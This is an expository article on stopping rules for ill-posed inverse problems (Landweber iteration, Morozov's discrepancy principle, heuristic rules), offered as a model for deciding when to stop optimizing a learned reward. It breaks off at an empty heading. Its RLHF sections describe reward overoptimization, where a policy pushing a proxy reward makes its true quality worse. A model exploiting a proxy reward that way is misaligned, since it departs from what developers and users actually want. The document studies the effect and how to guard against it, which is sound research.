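# Discrepancy and balancing principles from inverse problems as stopping rules for optimizing a learned reward

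## Why can running an optimizer for longer make the answer worse?

Early stopping means halting an iterative computation before it converges, because later results would be worse than earlier ones. Mathematicians have studied it most closely for inverse problems, where the goal is to recover an unknown quantity from indirect, noisy measurements. A gradient method typically approaches the true answer and then drifts away from it. Two rules, Morozov's discrepancy principle and Lepskii's balancing principle, give a stopping point close to the best one without requiring the true answer. Machine learning has a problem that looks similar. Developers train language models to score well on a reward function learned from human judgements, and past some point a higher score can go with worse responses. This section starts with inverse problems because they are much easier to state exactly.

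### Dividing by small numbers

For an out-of-focus photograph, the forward problem is to compute the blurred picture from the sharp one. This is easy because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the sharp picture. Recovering the sharp picture from the blurred one is the inverse problem. The two pictures are related by y = Ax + noise, where x is the sharp picture, A is the blur and y is what the camera recorded.

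If A has an inverse, applying it to y can give a bad answer even when the noise in y is very small. *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2025) shows this with a blurred barcode, adding random errors so small that plots of the noisy and clean data look almost the same. The recovered barcode is bad with 0.1% noise and useless with 1%. Elsewhere, the paper reports catastrophic errors from 0.001% noise.

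The singular values of A explain the damage. For any matrix A there is a set of perpendicular directions for the unknown, and a matching set for the data, such that A only stretches or shrinks: it takes the component of x along the i-th direction, multiplies it by a number λᵢ ≥ 0, and places the result along the i-th direction of the data. The numbers λᵢ are the singular values. In these coordinates the big matrix problem falls apart into separate one-line problems,

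yᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the data error in that coordinate. Solving for xᵢ means dividing by λᵢ, which gives xᵢ + eᵢ/λᵢ. Where λᵢ is small, a small data error becomes a big error in the answer.

In blurring, the small singular values correspond to fine detail, because a blur removes it. In the test problem of *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022), the largest singular value is about 10^13 times the smallest. If the largest is 1, a data error of one millionth in the coordinate with the smallest singular value becomes an error of about ten million in the picture.

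Some inverse problems are less severe. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, works out the case of differentiation, where A is integration and the n-th singular value is 2/((2n − 1)π). Recovering the derivative multiplies an error in the tenth coordinate by about 30 and one in the hundredth by about 313, which is large but manageable. Clason warns that when the singular values fall exponentially, one can generally expect only a very rough approximation.

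### Landweber iteration

Instead of dividing by λᵢ in one go, one can approach the quotient gradually. Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the squared misfit between Ax and the data, started from a fixed guess, here zero:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Aᵀ(y − Axₖ).

The vector y − Axₖ is the residual, the difference between the data and the current iterate's prediction. Anyone who has the data can compute it. The step size is 1, which is safe as long as no singular value of A exceeds 1, and we can always rescale the problem to ensure this. Landweber proposed the method for such problems in 1951. According to Clason, he proved that it converges when some x fits the data exactly, and for other data wrote only that "such a sequence may give useful successive approximations".

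In the singular coordinates each step replaces xᵢ by (1 − λᵢ²)xᵢ + λᵢyᵢ. The naive answer yᵢ/λᵢ is a fixed point of this update, and every step shrinks the distance to it by the factor 1 − λᵢ². Starting from zero, after k steps the iterate is therefore

xₖ,ᵢ = [1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ] · yᵢ/λᵢ.

The bracket is the filter factor, which *Projected iterated Tikhonov regularization in low precision* (2025) gives in the same form. It rises from 0 to 1 at a speed that depends heavily on λᵢ. With λᵢ = 1 it reaches 1 in a single step. With λᵢ = 0.1 it needs 69 steps to reach one half, and with λᵢ = 0.01 about 6,900. Running more steps therefore brings in more coordinates, starting with the harmless ones, where λᵢ is large, and ending with the dangerous ones, where λᵢ is small.

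Putting yᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + eᵢ into the formula gives the error of the iterate:

xₖ,ᵢ − xᵢ = −(1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ xᵢ + [1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ] · eᵢ/λᵢ.

The term with xᵢ is the part of the truth that the iteration has not yet recovered. Statisticians call it the bias, and it shrinks with every step. The term with eᵢ is the noise error, which grows with every step from zero towards eᵢ/λᵢ. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) points out that this limit is largest in the coordinates with small singular values, but that these coordinates also take the longest to reach it. Stopping early helps because of this delay.

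We can also bound the noise error in advance without knowing x. The filter factor is at most 1 and at most kλᵢ², so its square is at most kλᵢ², and the filter factor divided by λᵢ is at most √k. After k steps, the noise error is therefore at most √k times the norm of the data error. The bias has no such bound without an assumption about the true solution.

Because one part of the error falls while the other rises, the total usually goes down and then up, which is called semiconvergence. It depends on the truth having most of its weight in the coordinates with large singular values, so that the iteration recovers a good part of it before much noise gets in. *The Image Deblurring Problem* states the corresponding condition for pictures, that fine detail must not dominate the original.

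### An example with two coordinates

Let A have singular values 1 and 0.1, let the true solution be (1, 1), and let the data errors be (0.1, 0.1). The data are then y₁ = 1 · 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and y₂ = 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

In coordinate 1 the filter factor is 1 − 0ᵏ, which equals 1 from the first step on. The iterate jumps to 1.1 and stays there, with an error of 0.1.

In coordinate 2 the filter factor is 1 − 0.99ᵏ and the naive answer is 0.2/0.1 = 2, twice the true value. The iterate is 2(1 − 0.99ᵏ), which rises from 0 toward 2 and passes the true value 1 when 0.99ᵏ = 1/2. This happens at k = ln 2 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 68.97. The nearest whole step is 69, where the error in this coordinate is about 0.0003.

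The reconstruction error, ‖xₖ − x‖, is the distance from the iterate xₖ to the true solution x. It starts at √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 and falls to √(0.1² + 0.0003²) ≈ 0.10 at step 69. If the iteration runs forever, it converges to (1.1, 2), where the error is √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005, ten times the error at step 69 and larger than the error after a single step.

The prediction error, ‖A(xₖ − x)‖, is the length of the error after applying A. In this example, A multiplies the error in coordinate 2 by 0.1.

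| Step | Coordinate 2 of the iterate | Reconstruction error | Prediction error | Norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.005 | 1.118 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.985 | 0.140 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.815 | 0.129 | 0.181 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.490 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
| 69 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1.268 | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| 200 | 1.732 | 0.739 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 1.987 | 0.992 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
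| Never stopped | 2 | 1.005 | 0.141 | 0 |

The residual decreases throughout the column, so one can't identify step 69 from it without also knowing how large the data errors are.

From step 1 onwards the prediction error stays between 0.10 and 0.142, while the reconstruction error changes by a factor of ten, so the choice of stopping step matters much more for recovering the sharp picture than for predicting the blurred one. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, call the prediction error "weak" and the reconstruction error "strong". In their formulas for random noise, each coordinate's contribution to the squared prediction error is its contribution to the squared reconstruction error times λᵢ². The prediction error therefore gives very little weight to the coordinates with small λᵢ, where noise does the most harm.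 In this example both errors are smallest at the same step because only one coordinate is still changing after step 1, but with many coordinates the two best stopping times can differ. The residual is also measured on the data side of A, so extending a guarantee about it to the reconstruction error takes a further argument.

The reconstruction error of 0.10 at step 69 is partly due to luck. The data error in coordinate 2 was positive, so the iterate passed through the true value before overshooting it. If the data error had been −0.1 instead, y₂ would have been exactly zero, the iterate would have stayed at zero in that coordinate, and no stopping time would have helped. The squared error in coordinate 2, averaged over both signs, is 0.99²ᵏ + (1 − 0.99ᵏ)². This is smallest when 0.99ᵏ = 1/2, so step 69 is still the best place to stop, but the root-mean-square reconstruction error there is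 about 0.71 rather than 0.10. That is still lower than the 1.005 from never stopping.

The best step depends on the true solution, so stopping at step 69 would not always work. With the same A and data errors, the best step is 1 if the true solution is (1, 0), because coordinate 2 then has nothing to recover, and 239 if the true solution is (1, 10). Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), in *EarlyStopping*, a paper on a software package for stopping rules, make the same point with two signals whose bias falls at different speeds. The best stopping time is called the oracle, because only someone who already had the true solution could find it. Hubmer, Sherina and colleagues (2022), in *A Numerical Comparison of Some Heuristic Stopping Rules for Nonlinear Landweber Iteration*, point out that the current noisy iterate is the only part of the error formula that is available. A usable rule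 has to get close to the oracle using the data and, if possible, some knowledge of how noisy they are.

### Optimizing a learned reward

In the machine-learning problem, the optimizer improves a policy, which for a language model is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, often as choices between two responses, and fit a second model that gives the preferred responses higher scores. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses score well.

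The scoring model is the learned reward. People also call it the proxy, since it takes the place of the developers' real objective, which is responses that people would judge to be good. Lambert calls this reward signal "at best a proxy objective". It has errors because it is fitted to a finite number of judgements.

Optimization starts from a reference policy, and the usual measure of how far the new policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response has a probability under the new policy and a probability under the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first divided by the second, over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies agree. A simple way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. The standard formula for its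 KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so drawing a hundred times as many responses moves the policy only about four times as far.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called it overoptimization when an optimizer pushes a learned reward so far that the true objective suffers. They used a large fixed reward model in place of human judges so that they could track the "true" score throughout. That score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

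An imperfect reward does not have to produce this semiconvergence-like curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking of responses is right, so choosing the best of more and more responses does no harm. The damage from an error depends both on its size and on whether optimization selects for it. Similarly, in the two-coordinate example, the two data errors were equal, but only the one in the coordinate with a small singular value grew.

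One way to guard against overoptimization is to fix in advance how far the policy may move. In the model of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), this KL budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. In inverse problems, this is called an a priori rule, because it uses the expected quality of the data and ignores how the particular run turns out. Clason distinguishes such rules from a posteriori ones, which use both the noise level and the data actually obtained. The examples with best steps 1, 69 and 239 show why one would want an a posteriori rule, since the noise was identical in all three and they could be distinguished only by their data.

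During training, developers can compute the current policy's learned reward and KL divergence from the reference, and perhaps estimate the learned reward's error, but they cannot compute the true reward. The question is whether they can decide when to stop with an a posteriori rule that uses only the learned reward and an estimate of its error. Such rules exist for linear inverse problems with a known noise level. The best known, the discrepancy principle, stops once the residual has fallen to roughly the size of the noise.

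## How does the discrepancy principle decide when to stop?

The discrepancy principle assumes data of the form y = Ax + e, where the error e can be any vector whose norm is at most a known noise level δ. Guarantees must hold even for the most harmful such error. Random noise is rarely that harmful and needs a different analysis.

The true solution has a residual too. Since y − Ax = e, even a perfect answer misses the data by up to δ. An iterate that misses by less than the truth does must have moved its predictions some way from Ax towards the error, so a closer fit is no sign of a better answer. Hanke, in *A Note on the Nonlinear Landweber Iteration*, summarizes Morozov's original proposal of 1966 as stopping once the misfit is on the order of the noise level. In its usual form the rule is to stop at the first step k for which

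‖y − Axₖ‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a fixed number a little above 1. The check costs nothing extra, because every Landweber step computes the residual anyway.

The factor τ is set above 1 because A may be unable to produce some of the error. If e lies entirely in directions that no Ax can reach, the residual falls towards δ without reaching it, and with τ = 1 the iteration might never stop. Vainikko (1983), in *The critical level of discrepancy in regularization methods*, studied the borderline case, where the residual must equal the noise level exactly. For the methods he considered, this choice gives convergence at the best possible rate in some cases and divergence in others.

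### Why the error falls while the residual is large

Write rₖ = y − Axₖ for the residual at step k, and suppose as before that the norm of A is at most 1. A Landweber step adds Aᵀrₖ to the iterate, so expanding the square gives

‖xₖ₊₁ − x‖² = ‖xₖ − x‖² + 2⟨xₖ − x, Aᵀrₖ⟩ + ‖Aᵀrₖ‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Moving A to the other side turns the middle term into 2⟨Axₖ − Ax, rₖ⟩. Since Axₖ = y − rₖ and Ax = y − e, the difference Axₖ − Ax is e − rₖ. The squared reconstruction error therefore changes by

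2⟨e, rₖ⟩ − 2‖rₖ‖² + ‖Aᵀrₖ‖².

The inner product ⟨e, rₖ⟩ is at most δ‖rₖ‖, and ‖Aᵀrₖ‖ is at most ‖rₖ‖. The change is therefore at most

2δ‖rₖ‖ − ‖rₖ‖² = ‖rₖ‖(2δ − ‖rₖ‖),

which is negative whenever the residual exceeds 2δ. So every step reduces the reconstruction error as long as the residual before the step is more than twice the noise level. Nobody needs the true solution to check this. Clason, whose notes contain this proof, recommends a τ below 2, since with a larger value the iteration can stop at a point where the next step would certainly have helped.

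Morozov's threshold was δ, however, and this argument only reaches 2δ. According to Hanke, the argument came from Defrise and De Mol in the 1980s, and Tautenhahn and Hämarik closed the gap for linear problems in 1999. The repair is short. The proof above was wasteful in replacing ‖Aᵀrₖ‖² by ‖rₖ‖². In the singular coordinates a Landweber step multiplies the i-th component of the residual by 1 − λᵢ², a number between 0 and 1. The amount thrown away, ‖rₖ‖² − ‖Aᵀrₖ‖², is the sum of (1 − λᵢ²) times the squared components of rₖ. That is at least the sum with (1 − λᵢ²)² in place of (1 − λᵢ²), which is just ‖rₖ₊₁‖². Keeping this term, the change in the squared error is at most

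2δ‖rₖ‖ − ‖rₖ‖² − ‖rₖ₊₁‖² ≤ 2‖rₖ‖(δ − ‖rₖ₊₁‖),

because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. A step therefore reduces the error whenever the residual *after* it still exceeds δ. If τ is at least 1, every step before the last one is an improvement, and only the final step, which takes the residual below the threshold, lacks a guarantee.

Hanke's own contribution concerns nonlinear problems, where a function F replaces the matrix A. How large τ must be then depends on how nonlinear F is. Let η bound the error of the linear approximation to F as a fraction of the actual change in F. The older theory needed τ > 2(1 + η)/(1 − 2η), so τ had to exceed 5 when η = 0.25. With the standard scaling of the problem, Hanke's bound for the same η is about 2.8, and it approaches 1 as the problem becomes linear. In practice η is usually unknown. Hubmer and colleagues report that people then pick τ by hand, often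 1.1 or 2, so the stopping rule still depends on judgement even when the noise level is certain.

### The two-coordinate example again

In the example with singular values 1 and 0.1, both data errors were 0.1, so δ = √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. This A is invertible, so it can reproduce any error and τ = 1 is safe. After the first step the residual is 0.2 · 0.99ᵏ, which first drops to 0.141 or less at step 35. Stopping there gives the iterate (1.1, 0.593) and a reconstruction error of about 0.42, well below the 1.005 from never stopping but above the minimum of 0.10 at step 69.

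The exact formula for the change in the squared error explains why the rule stops too soon. The proof replaced ⟨e, rₖ⟩ by δ‖rₖ‖, as if the whole data error pointed along the residual. From step 1 onwards, the residual lies entirely in coordinate 2. The data error there is only 0.1, and the other 0.1 is already in the first coordinate of the iterate, which later steps don't change. With the correct value of ⟨e, rₖ⟩, the formula shows that the error keeps falling until the residual is about 0.1, at step 69. Benvenuto and Campi (2019), in *A discrepancy principle for the Landweber iteration based on risk minimization*, derive the same formula and observe that the discrepancy principle often stops while further steps would still help. Using the formula directly would require ⟨e, rₖ⟩, which we can't observe, though we can estimate its average if the noise is random.

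With the same A and errors, the rule also adapts to the other two true solutions considered earlier, (1, 0) and (1, 10):

| True solution | Best step | Error at the best step | Step chosen with τ = 1 | Error at the chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 69 | 0.10 | 35 | 0.42 |
| (1, 10) | 239 | 0.10 | 205 | 0.41 |

The discrepancy principle stops 34 steps early in the second and third cases, for the same reason. A larger τ makes it stop even earlier. With τ = 1.1, the iteration for the solution (1, 1) stops at step 26, where the error is 0.55.

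### Source conditions and rates

As the measurements improve and δ shrinks towards zero, the iterate that the discrepancy principle selects converges to the true solution. However, Clason shows that for a genuinely ill-posed problem, no method can guarantee a convergence rate that holds for all solutions. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) likewise shows that Landweber iteration with Morozov's rule can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is because the true solution might have most of its weight in coordinates where λᵢ is tiny, and those coordinates barely affect the data.

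A source condition rules this out. It requires that

xᵢ = λᵢ^ν wᵢ, with ‖w‖ ≤ ρ,

for some positive numbers ν and ρ. Where λᵢ is small, xᵢ has to be small as well, and a bigger ν makes the requirement stricter. Since operators such as blurring and integration smooth their inputs, this amounts to a smoothness assumption on x. In one of Clason's examples, where A is an integral operator, ν = 2 implies that x has a second derivative of norm at most ρ.

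The best possible rate follows from an unlucky case. Let the true solution have a single nonzero coordinate, xᵢ = ρλᵢ^ν. Its effect on the data is then ρλᵢ^(ν+1). If this equals δ, the data error can cancel it exactly, so that y = 0. Landweber iteration started from zero then stays at zero, and its error is the whole of xᵢ. Eliminating λᵢ gives an error of

δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1)).

Clason proves that no regularization method can improve on this bound in the worst case. He calls a method order optimal if its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the bound, and shows that Landweber iteration with the discrepancy principle is order optimal for every ν > 0 and every τ > 1.

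The proof bounds the bias and the noise error separately. If b is the bias at the stopping step, Ab is the residual that would remain with perfect data. This differs by at most δ from the actual residual, which is at most τδ, so ‖Ab‖ ≤ (τ + 1)δ. Since b also satisfies the source condition with the same ν and ρ, a standard inequality bounds ‖b‖ by the optimal expression with (τ + 1)δ in place of δ. *Morozov's Discrepancy Principle under General Source Conditions* (Nair, Schock and Tautenhahn, 2003) uses this argument for a family of regularization methods. The noise error, as before, is at most √k · δ after k steps. Clason shows that the rule stops after at most a constant times δ^(−2/(ν+1)) steps, and substituting this into √k · δ gives the power ν/(ν + 1) again.

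The rule doesn't use ν. The right number of steps depends on how smooth the solution is, so fixing that number in advance would require knowing the smoothness. The residual indirectly reflects the smoothness, because it falls quickly when the solution is smooth, and the iteration then stops early. For noise-free data, the 2015 paper *Tikhonov and Landweber convergence rates* shows that the rate at which Landweber iterates converge characterizes how smooth the solution is.

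Even without a source condition there is a limit on the number of steps. With perfect data each step lowers the squared error by at least ‖rₖ‖². The squared error starts at ‖x‖² and can't become negative, and the residuals never increase, so after k steps ‖rₖ‖ is at most ‖x‖/√k. An error in the data adds at most δ to this. The residual is therefore below τδ by the time k reaches about

‖x‖² / ((τ − 1)²δ²).

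Halving the noise level can quadruple the number of steps. This worst-case bound is often loose. For the two-coordinate example with τ = 1.1, it gives 10,000 steps, while the iteration stops at 26. The bound grows more slowly with a source condition. If δ falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 10,000 with no source condition, 100 with ν = 1 and 10 with ν = 3. The error bound then falls by a factor of 10 for ν = 1 and about 32 for ν = 3. Smoother solutions therefore need fewer steps and are easier to recover accurately. Clason remarks that plain Landweber iteration still tends to need too many steps in practice, and people have developed faster variants. *Anderson-Accelerated Landweber Iteration with Regularization Guarantees for Nonlinear Ill-Posed Problems* (2026) uses the discrepancy principle to stop one of these variants, with a worst-case bound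 that still grows like δ⁻².

For problems whose singular values fall exponentially, source conditions with powers of λᵢ are usually too strong. Nair and colleagues use a weaker, logarithmic condition for these problems, and the discrepancy principle is again order optimal. But the rate is very slow. In a typical case the error bound is proportional to 1/ln(1/δ²), so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves it. No stopping rule could do much better, because the missing information isn't in the data.

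### Setting the noise level wrongly

All of this takes δ as given. Real (2023), in *Hanke–Raus rule for Landweber iteration in Banach spaces*, warns that an estimate which is too high or too low can cost a lot of accuracy. For the two-coordinate example with true solution (1, 1), where the correct value is 0.141, the rule with τ = 1 gives:

| Assumed noise level | Stopping step | Reconstruction error |
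|---|---|---|
| Twice the correct value | 1 | 0.985 |
| Correct | 35 | 0.419 |
| Half | 104 | 0.313 |
| A quarter | 173 | 0.656 |
| A tenth | 264 | 0.865 |
| Zero | never | 1.005 |

Giving the rule half the true noise level happens to help here, because the rule stops too soon with the correct value. Doubling the value is the most harmful of the finite errors, because the iteration then stops before recovering much in coordinate 2.

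In the worst-case theory, overestimating δ by a constant factor has the same effect as choosing a larger τ. The constant in the error bound gets worse, but the error still shrinks at the optimal rate as the data improve. The theory gives no such guarantee for an underestimate. Once τ times the assumed noise level is below the part of the noise that A cannot reproduce, the residual never reaches the threshold and the iteration goes on to fit the noise. A cautious user would therefore err on the high side, even though this sometimes means stopping far too early.

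### Can a rule do without the noise level?

Besides a priori and a posteriori stopping rules, Clason describes heuristic rules, which use the data but not the noise level. Such rules would be convenient because the noise level is often unknown. In 1985 Bakushinskii proved that no heuristic rule can converge in the worst case for an ill-posed problem, a result now known as the Bakushinskii veto.

The proof uses the fact that the same data can be a perfect measurement of one solution and a noisy measurement of another. Suppose a heuristic rule converges, in the sense that its worst-case error vanishes as δ goes to zero. Given perfect data Ax, the rule must return x exactly, because these data are consistent with every noise level, however small. Since the problem is ill-posed, there are other solutions x₁, x₂, … that stay at distance 1 from x while their data Axₙ approach Ax. We can construct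 them by changing x by one unit in a coordinate with a smaller and smaller singular value. Given the data Axₙ, the rule must return xₙ, for the same reason that it returns x for Ax. But Axₙ is also a noisy version of Ax, with noise that tends to zero, so the rule's answers must converge to x. This is a contradiction, because every xₙ is at distance 1 from x.

The two-coordinate example shows the same ambiguity. The data (1.1, 0.2) are exactly what the solution (1.1, 2) would produce without noise, and in that case the iteration should never stop. If the noise level is 0.141, the true solution could be (1, 1), and then the iteration should stop early. A rule that uses only the data must make the same choice in both cases. If the analogy with a learned reward holds, a rule based only on the learned reward's curve would have no worst-case guarantee either, and developers would need a separate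 estimate of the reward's error.

Clason points out two ways around the veto. First, it doesn't apply to problems with finitely many coordinates, such as this example, although any guarantee there must get worse as the number of coordinates grows. Second, the worst case requires noise that looks like the output of A. Blurring and integration have smooth outputs, and real noise is usually rough, so in practice one can often distinguish the noise from the output.

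### Heuristic rules

Heuristic rules mostly work by minimizing some computable quantity over the whole run. Hubmer and colleagues list several for Landweber iteration. One of them picks the step that minimizes

√k · ‖y − Axₖ‖.

Clason calls this the Hanke–Raus rule, while Hubmer and colleagues call it the heuristic discrepancy principle and use "Hanke–Raus" for a closely related rule. It makes sense given the bound √k · δ on the noise error. At first the residual falls quickly and the product decreases. Later the residual levels off near the noise level, because A can't reproduce the rest of the noise, and the product grows like √k · δ. The minimum should come roughly where the noise begins to dominate. The quasi-optimality rule minimizes ‖x₂ₖ − xₖ‖, the distance the iterate would move if the number of steps doubled, and doesn't use the residual. It aims to stop where the iterate is nearly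 stationary, after it has recovered most of the signal but before it has picked up much noise.

Both rules depend on the noise being rough enough. For linear problems, Hubmer and colleagues make this precise by requiring the noise in the coordinates with small singular values to be at least a fixed fraction of a weighted total of the noise in the others. This condition tends to hold for ordinary random noise, but it can fail when the singular values fall faster than exponentially, as in reconstructing an earlier temperature distribution from a later one. It can also fail when the problem is almost well-posed, because A then smooths so little that even perfect data look rough.

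Real proves convergence for a version that multiplies a power of the residual by k + a, where a is a constant of at least 1. He assumes that the residual never drops below a fixed fraction of the actual data error. He calls this condition abstract and hard to verify, and illustrates it with numerical examples. The two-coordinate example violates it because its residual goes to zero. In that example, √k · ‖y − Axₖ‖ rises until about step 50 and then falls to zero, so its minimum after the start is at infinity, the worst place to stop. Hubmer and colleagues warn of this effect for every finite-dimensional problem and advise an upper limit on the number of steps. They also find that the quantities typically have a misleading minimum in the first few iterations. A user therefore has to run well past a promising minimum before trusting it, whereas the discrepancy principle can end the run as soon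 as its condition is met.

In their numerical comparison, they added random noise to nonlinear problems with known solutions and used each rule to choose a stopping step. When they estimated the diffusion coefficient in a differential equation, quasi-optimality did slightly better than the discrepancy principle, even though the discrepancy principle used the correct noise level. When they recovered the elastic properties of a material, the heuristic discrepancy and Hanke–Raus rules failed entirely because the quantities they minimize only increased. Quasi-optimality also failed there at high noise levels but worked very well at low ones. The discrepancy principle did poorly at high noise in the same test, which the researchers attribute to their cautious choice of τ = 4. Heuristic rules can therefore be competitive, but it is hard to know beforehand which will work on a new problem.

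### When A is uncertain as well

Sometimes the error is in the operator too. In astronomy, for example, unknown physical conditions can change how a telescope blurs its images. Suppose the user has a matrix Aₕ in place of A, and knows only that the norm of the difference is at most h. The true solution then has a residual of at most

δ + h‖x‖,

because replacing A by Aₕ shifts its predictions by up to h‖x‖. A threshold of δ alone would ask for too close a fit. Since ‖x‖ is unknown, the generalized discrepancy principle uses the size of the current solution and stops when ‖y − Aₕxₖ‖ falls to δ + h‖xₖ‖, possibly times a constant. The tolerance grows with the size of the solution, because an error in the operator does more harm to the predictions of a large solution than to those of a small one.

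Goncharsky, Leonov and Yagola introduced the idea in *A generalization of the discrepancy principle for the case of an operator* (1972) and followed it with *A generalized residual principle* (1973). In *On the generalized discrepancy principle for Tikhonov regularization in Hilbert scales* (2009), Lu, Pereverzev and colleagues give a simple proof for Tikhonov regularization, which minimizes the squared misfit plus α‖x‖². The penalty weight α replaces the number of steps, and they choose it so that the residual equals δ plus h times the norm of the solution.

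The tolerance δ + ht grows with the norm t of the computed solution, but Lu and colleagues show that the computed solution is never larger than the true solution x, so the tolerance is at most δ + h‖x‖. The Tikhonov solution minimizes misfit plus penalty, so its total is no larger than that of the true solution. Its total is (δ + ht)² + αt², and the total for the true solution is at most the same expression with t = ‖x‖. The expression increases with t, so t ≤ ‖x‖. The resulting error bound has the familiar form for ν up to 1, with δ + h‖x‖ in place of δ.

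In the two-coordinate example, an uncertainty of h = 0.02 moves the stopping point from step 35 to step 20, where the error is 0.64 instead of 0.42. This happens even if the matrix used is exactly right, because the rule has to allow for errors in it.

Lu and colleagues also found that the result depends on how one measures the size of the solution. They consider penalties on roughness, where a derivative replaces x in the norm, and multiply that norm by a constant β. This constant makes no difference when the operator is exact, because α can absorb it, but it changes the tolerance when the operator is uncertain. If β is very large, a solution close to zero satisfies the rule, and if β is very small, the tolerance leaves out the uncertainty in A and the solution generally oscillates wildly. The user therefore has to choose a sensible β as well as estimate δ and h.

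## What changes when the noise is random?

Real measurement errors are usually closer to random draws than to the worst case that the discrepancy principle guards against, and so is much of the disagreement between people who judge the same response. The standard statistical model is

yᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + δεᵢ, for i = 1, …, D,

where the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables and D is the number of data coordinates. From here on δ is the standard deviation of the error in one coordinate, and no longer a bound on the whole error vector.

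The squared norm of that vector is δ² times the sum of the εᵢ². It averages Dδ², with a standard deviation of √(2D)·δ². With D = 10,000 this is 10,000δ² give or take 141δ², so the norm is about 100δ and varies by less than 1%. The norm depends on D as well as on the measuring device. A photograph with four times as many pixels has twice the noise norm, even if each pixel is just as noisy.

### Why the worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

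Using √D·δ as the noise level in the worst-case theory gives bounds that are far too large, because independent errors partly cancel. The proofs for the discrepancy principle bounded ⟨e, v⟩, the inner product of the error e with another vector v, as if the two pointed the same way. If e is random and v is fixed, the products eᵢvᵢ have mixed signs, and their sum is typically about δ‖v‖. The worst case is √D·δ‖v‖, which is 100 times larger when D = 10,000.

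The bound on the noise error after k steps, √k times the norm of the noise, has the same weakness. Suppose λᵢ = 1/√i, δ = 0.01 and D = 10,000. After 100 Landweber steps the bound is 10, while the root-mean-square noise error is about 2. If D rises to a million, the bound rises to 100 but the root-mean-square error rises only to about 3, because nearly all the added noise is in coordinates that the iteration has hardly changed.

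The best possible rates differ too. Suppose λᵢ falls like i^(−p) and the solution has smoothness β, meaning that the sum of i^(2β)xᵢ² is bounded. The worst-case error is then of order δ^(β/(β+p)), while for random noise Blanchard and colleagues give δ^(2β/(2β+2p+1)). With β = p = 1, the exponents are 1/2 and 2/5. The exponent for random noise is smaller because δ now measures the noise in a single coordinate, and every coordinate is noisy.

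### The threshold Dδ²

For random noise, Blanchard and colleagues recommend stopping at the first step where

‖y − Axₖ‖² ≤ Dδ².

This rule looks like Morozov's with the average noise norm as the noise level, but the justification is different. The argument is easiest to follow for truncated SVD, which recovers the coordinates one at a time. After m steps, it has set the first m coordinates to yᵢ/λᵢ and left the others at zero. *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation* (Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß, 2017) analyses the same stopping rule for this method.

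The squared residual after m steps is the sum of yᵢ² over the coordinates not yet recovered. On average, each of them contributes λᵢ²xᵢ² from the solution and δ² from the noise. Write Bₘ for the sum of λᵢ²xᵢ² over these coordinates. This is the squared prediction bias. The rest of the expected squared prediction error is the prediction variance, which is mδ², since each recovered coordinate brings in its own noise. The average squared residual is therefore

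Bₘ + (D − m)δ² = Dδ² + (Bₘ − mδ²).

The expected squared residual is above Dδ² while the squared bias exceeds the variance, and below Dδ² afterwards. A rule with this threshold is therefore meant to stop at the step where the two are equal, and using it doesn't require knowing x.

The step where the squared bias equals the variance is a good place to stop, though not always the best. If both equal c there, the expected squared error is 2c. The squared bias is at least c at every earlier step, and the variance is at least c at every later one, so the error from stopping there is at most twice the smallest possible. A rule that decides at each step whether to stop can't find the exact optimum, because that depends on how quickly the bias would fall in later steps.

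Landweber iteration recovers all coordinates gradually. After k steps, its filter factors are γᵢ = 1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ, and the i-th coordinate of the residual is (1 − γᵢ)yᵢ. Averaged over the noise, the squared residual is the squared prediction bias plus δ² times the sum of (1 − γᵢ)². The second term doesn't depend on x, so one can compute it and subtract it from the squared residual. This gives a bias-corrected residual, which is an unbiased estimate of the squared prediction bias.

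The simple threshold Dδ² tends to stop Landweber iteration too soon. The average squared residual reaches this threshold when the squared bias equals δ² times the sum of 2γᵢ − γᵢ². The variance is δ² times the sum of γᵢ², which is never larger because γᵢ is at most 1. For example, with λᵢ = 1/√i and D = 10,000, a run that meets the threshold after 200 steps still has a squared bias about five times its variance. Blanchard and colleagues report much better results in practice with a lower threshold, though they keep Dδ² in their published simulations.

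### What the rule guarantees

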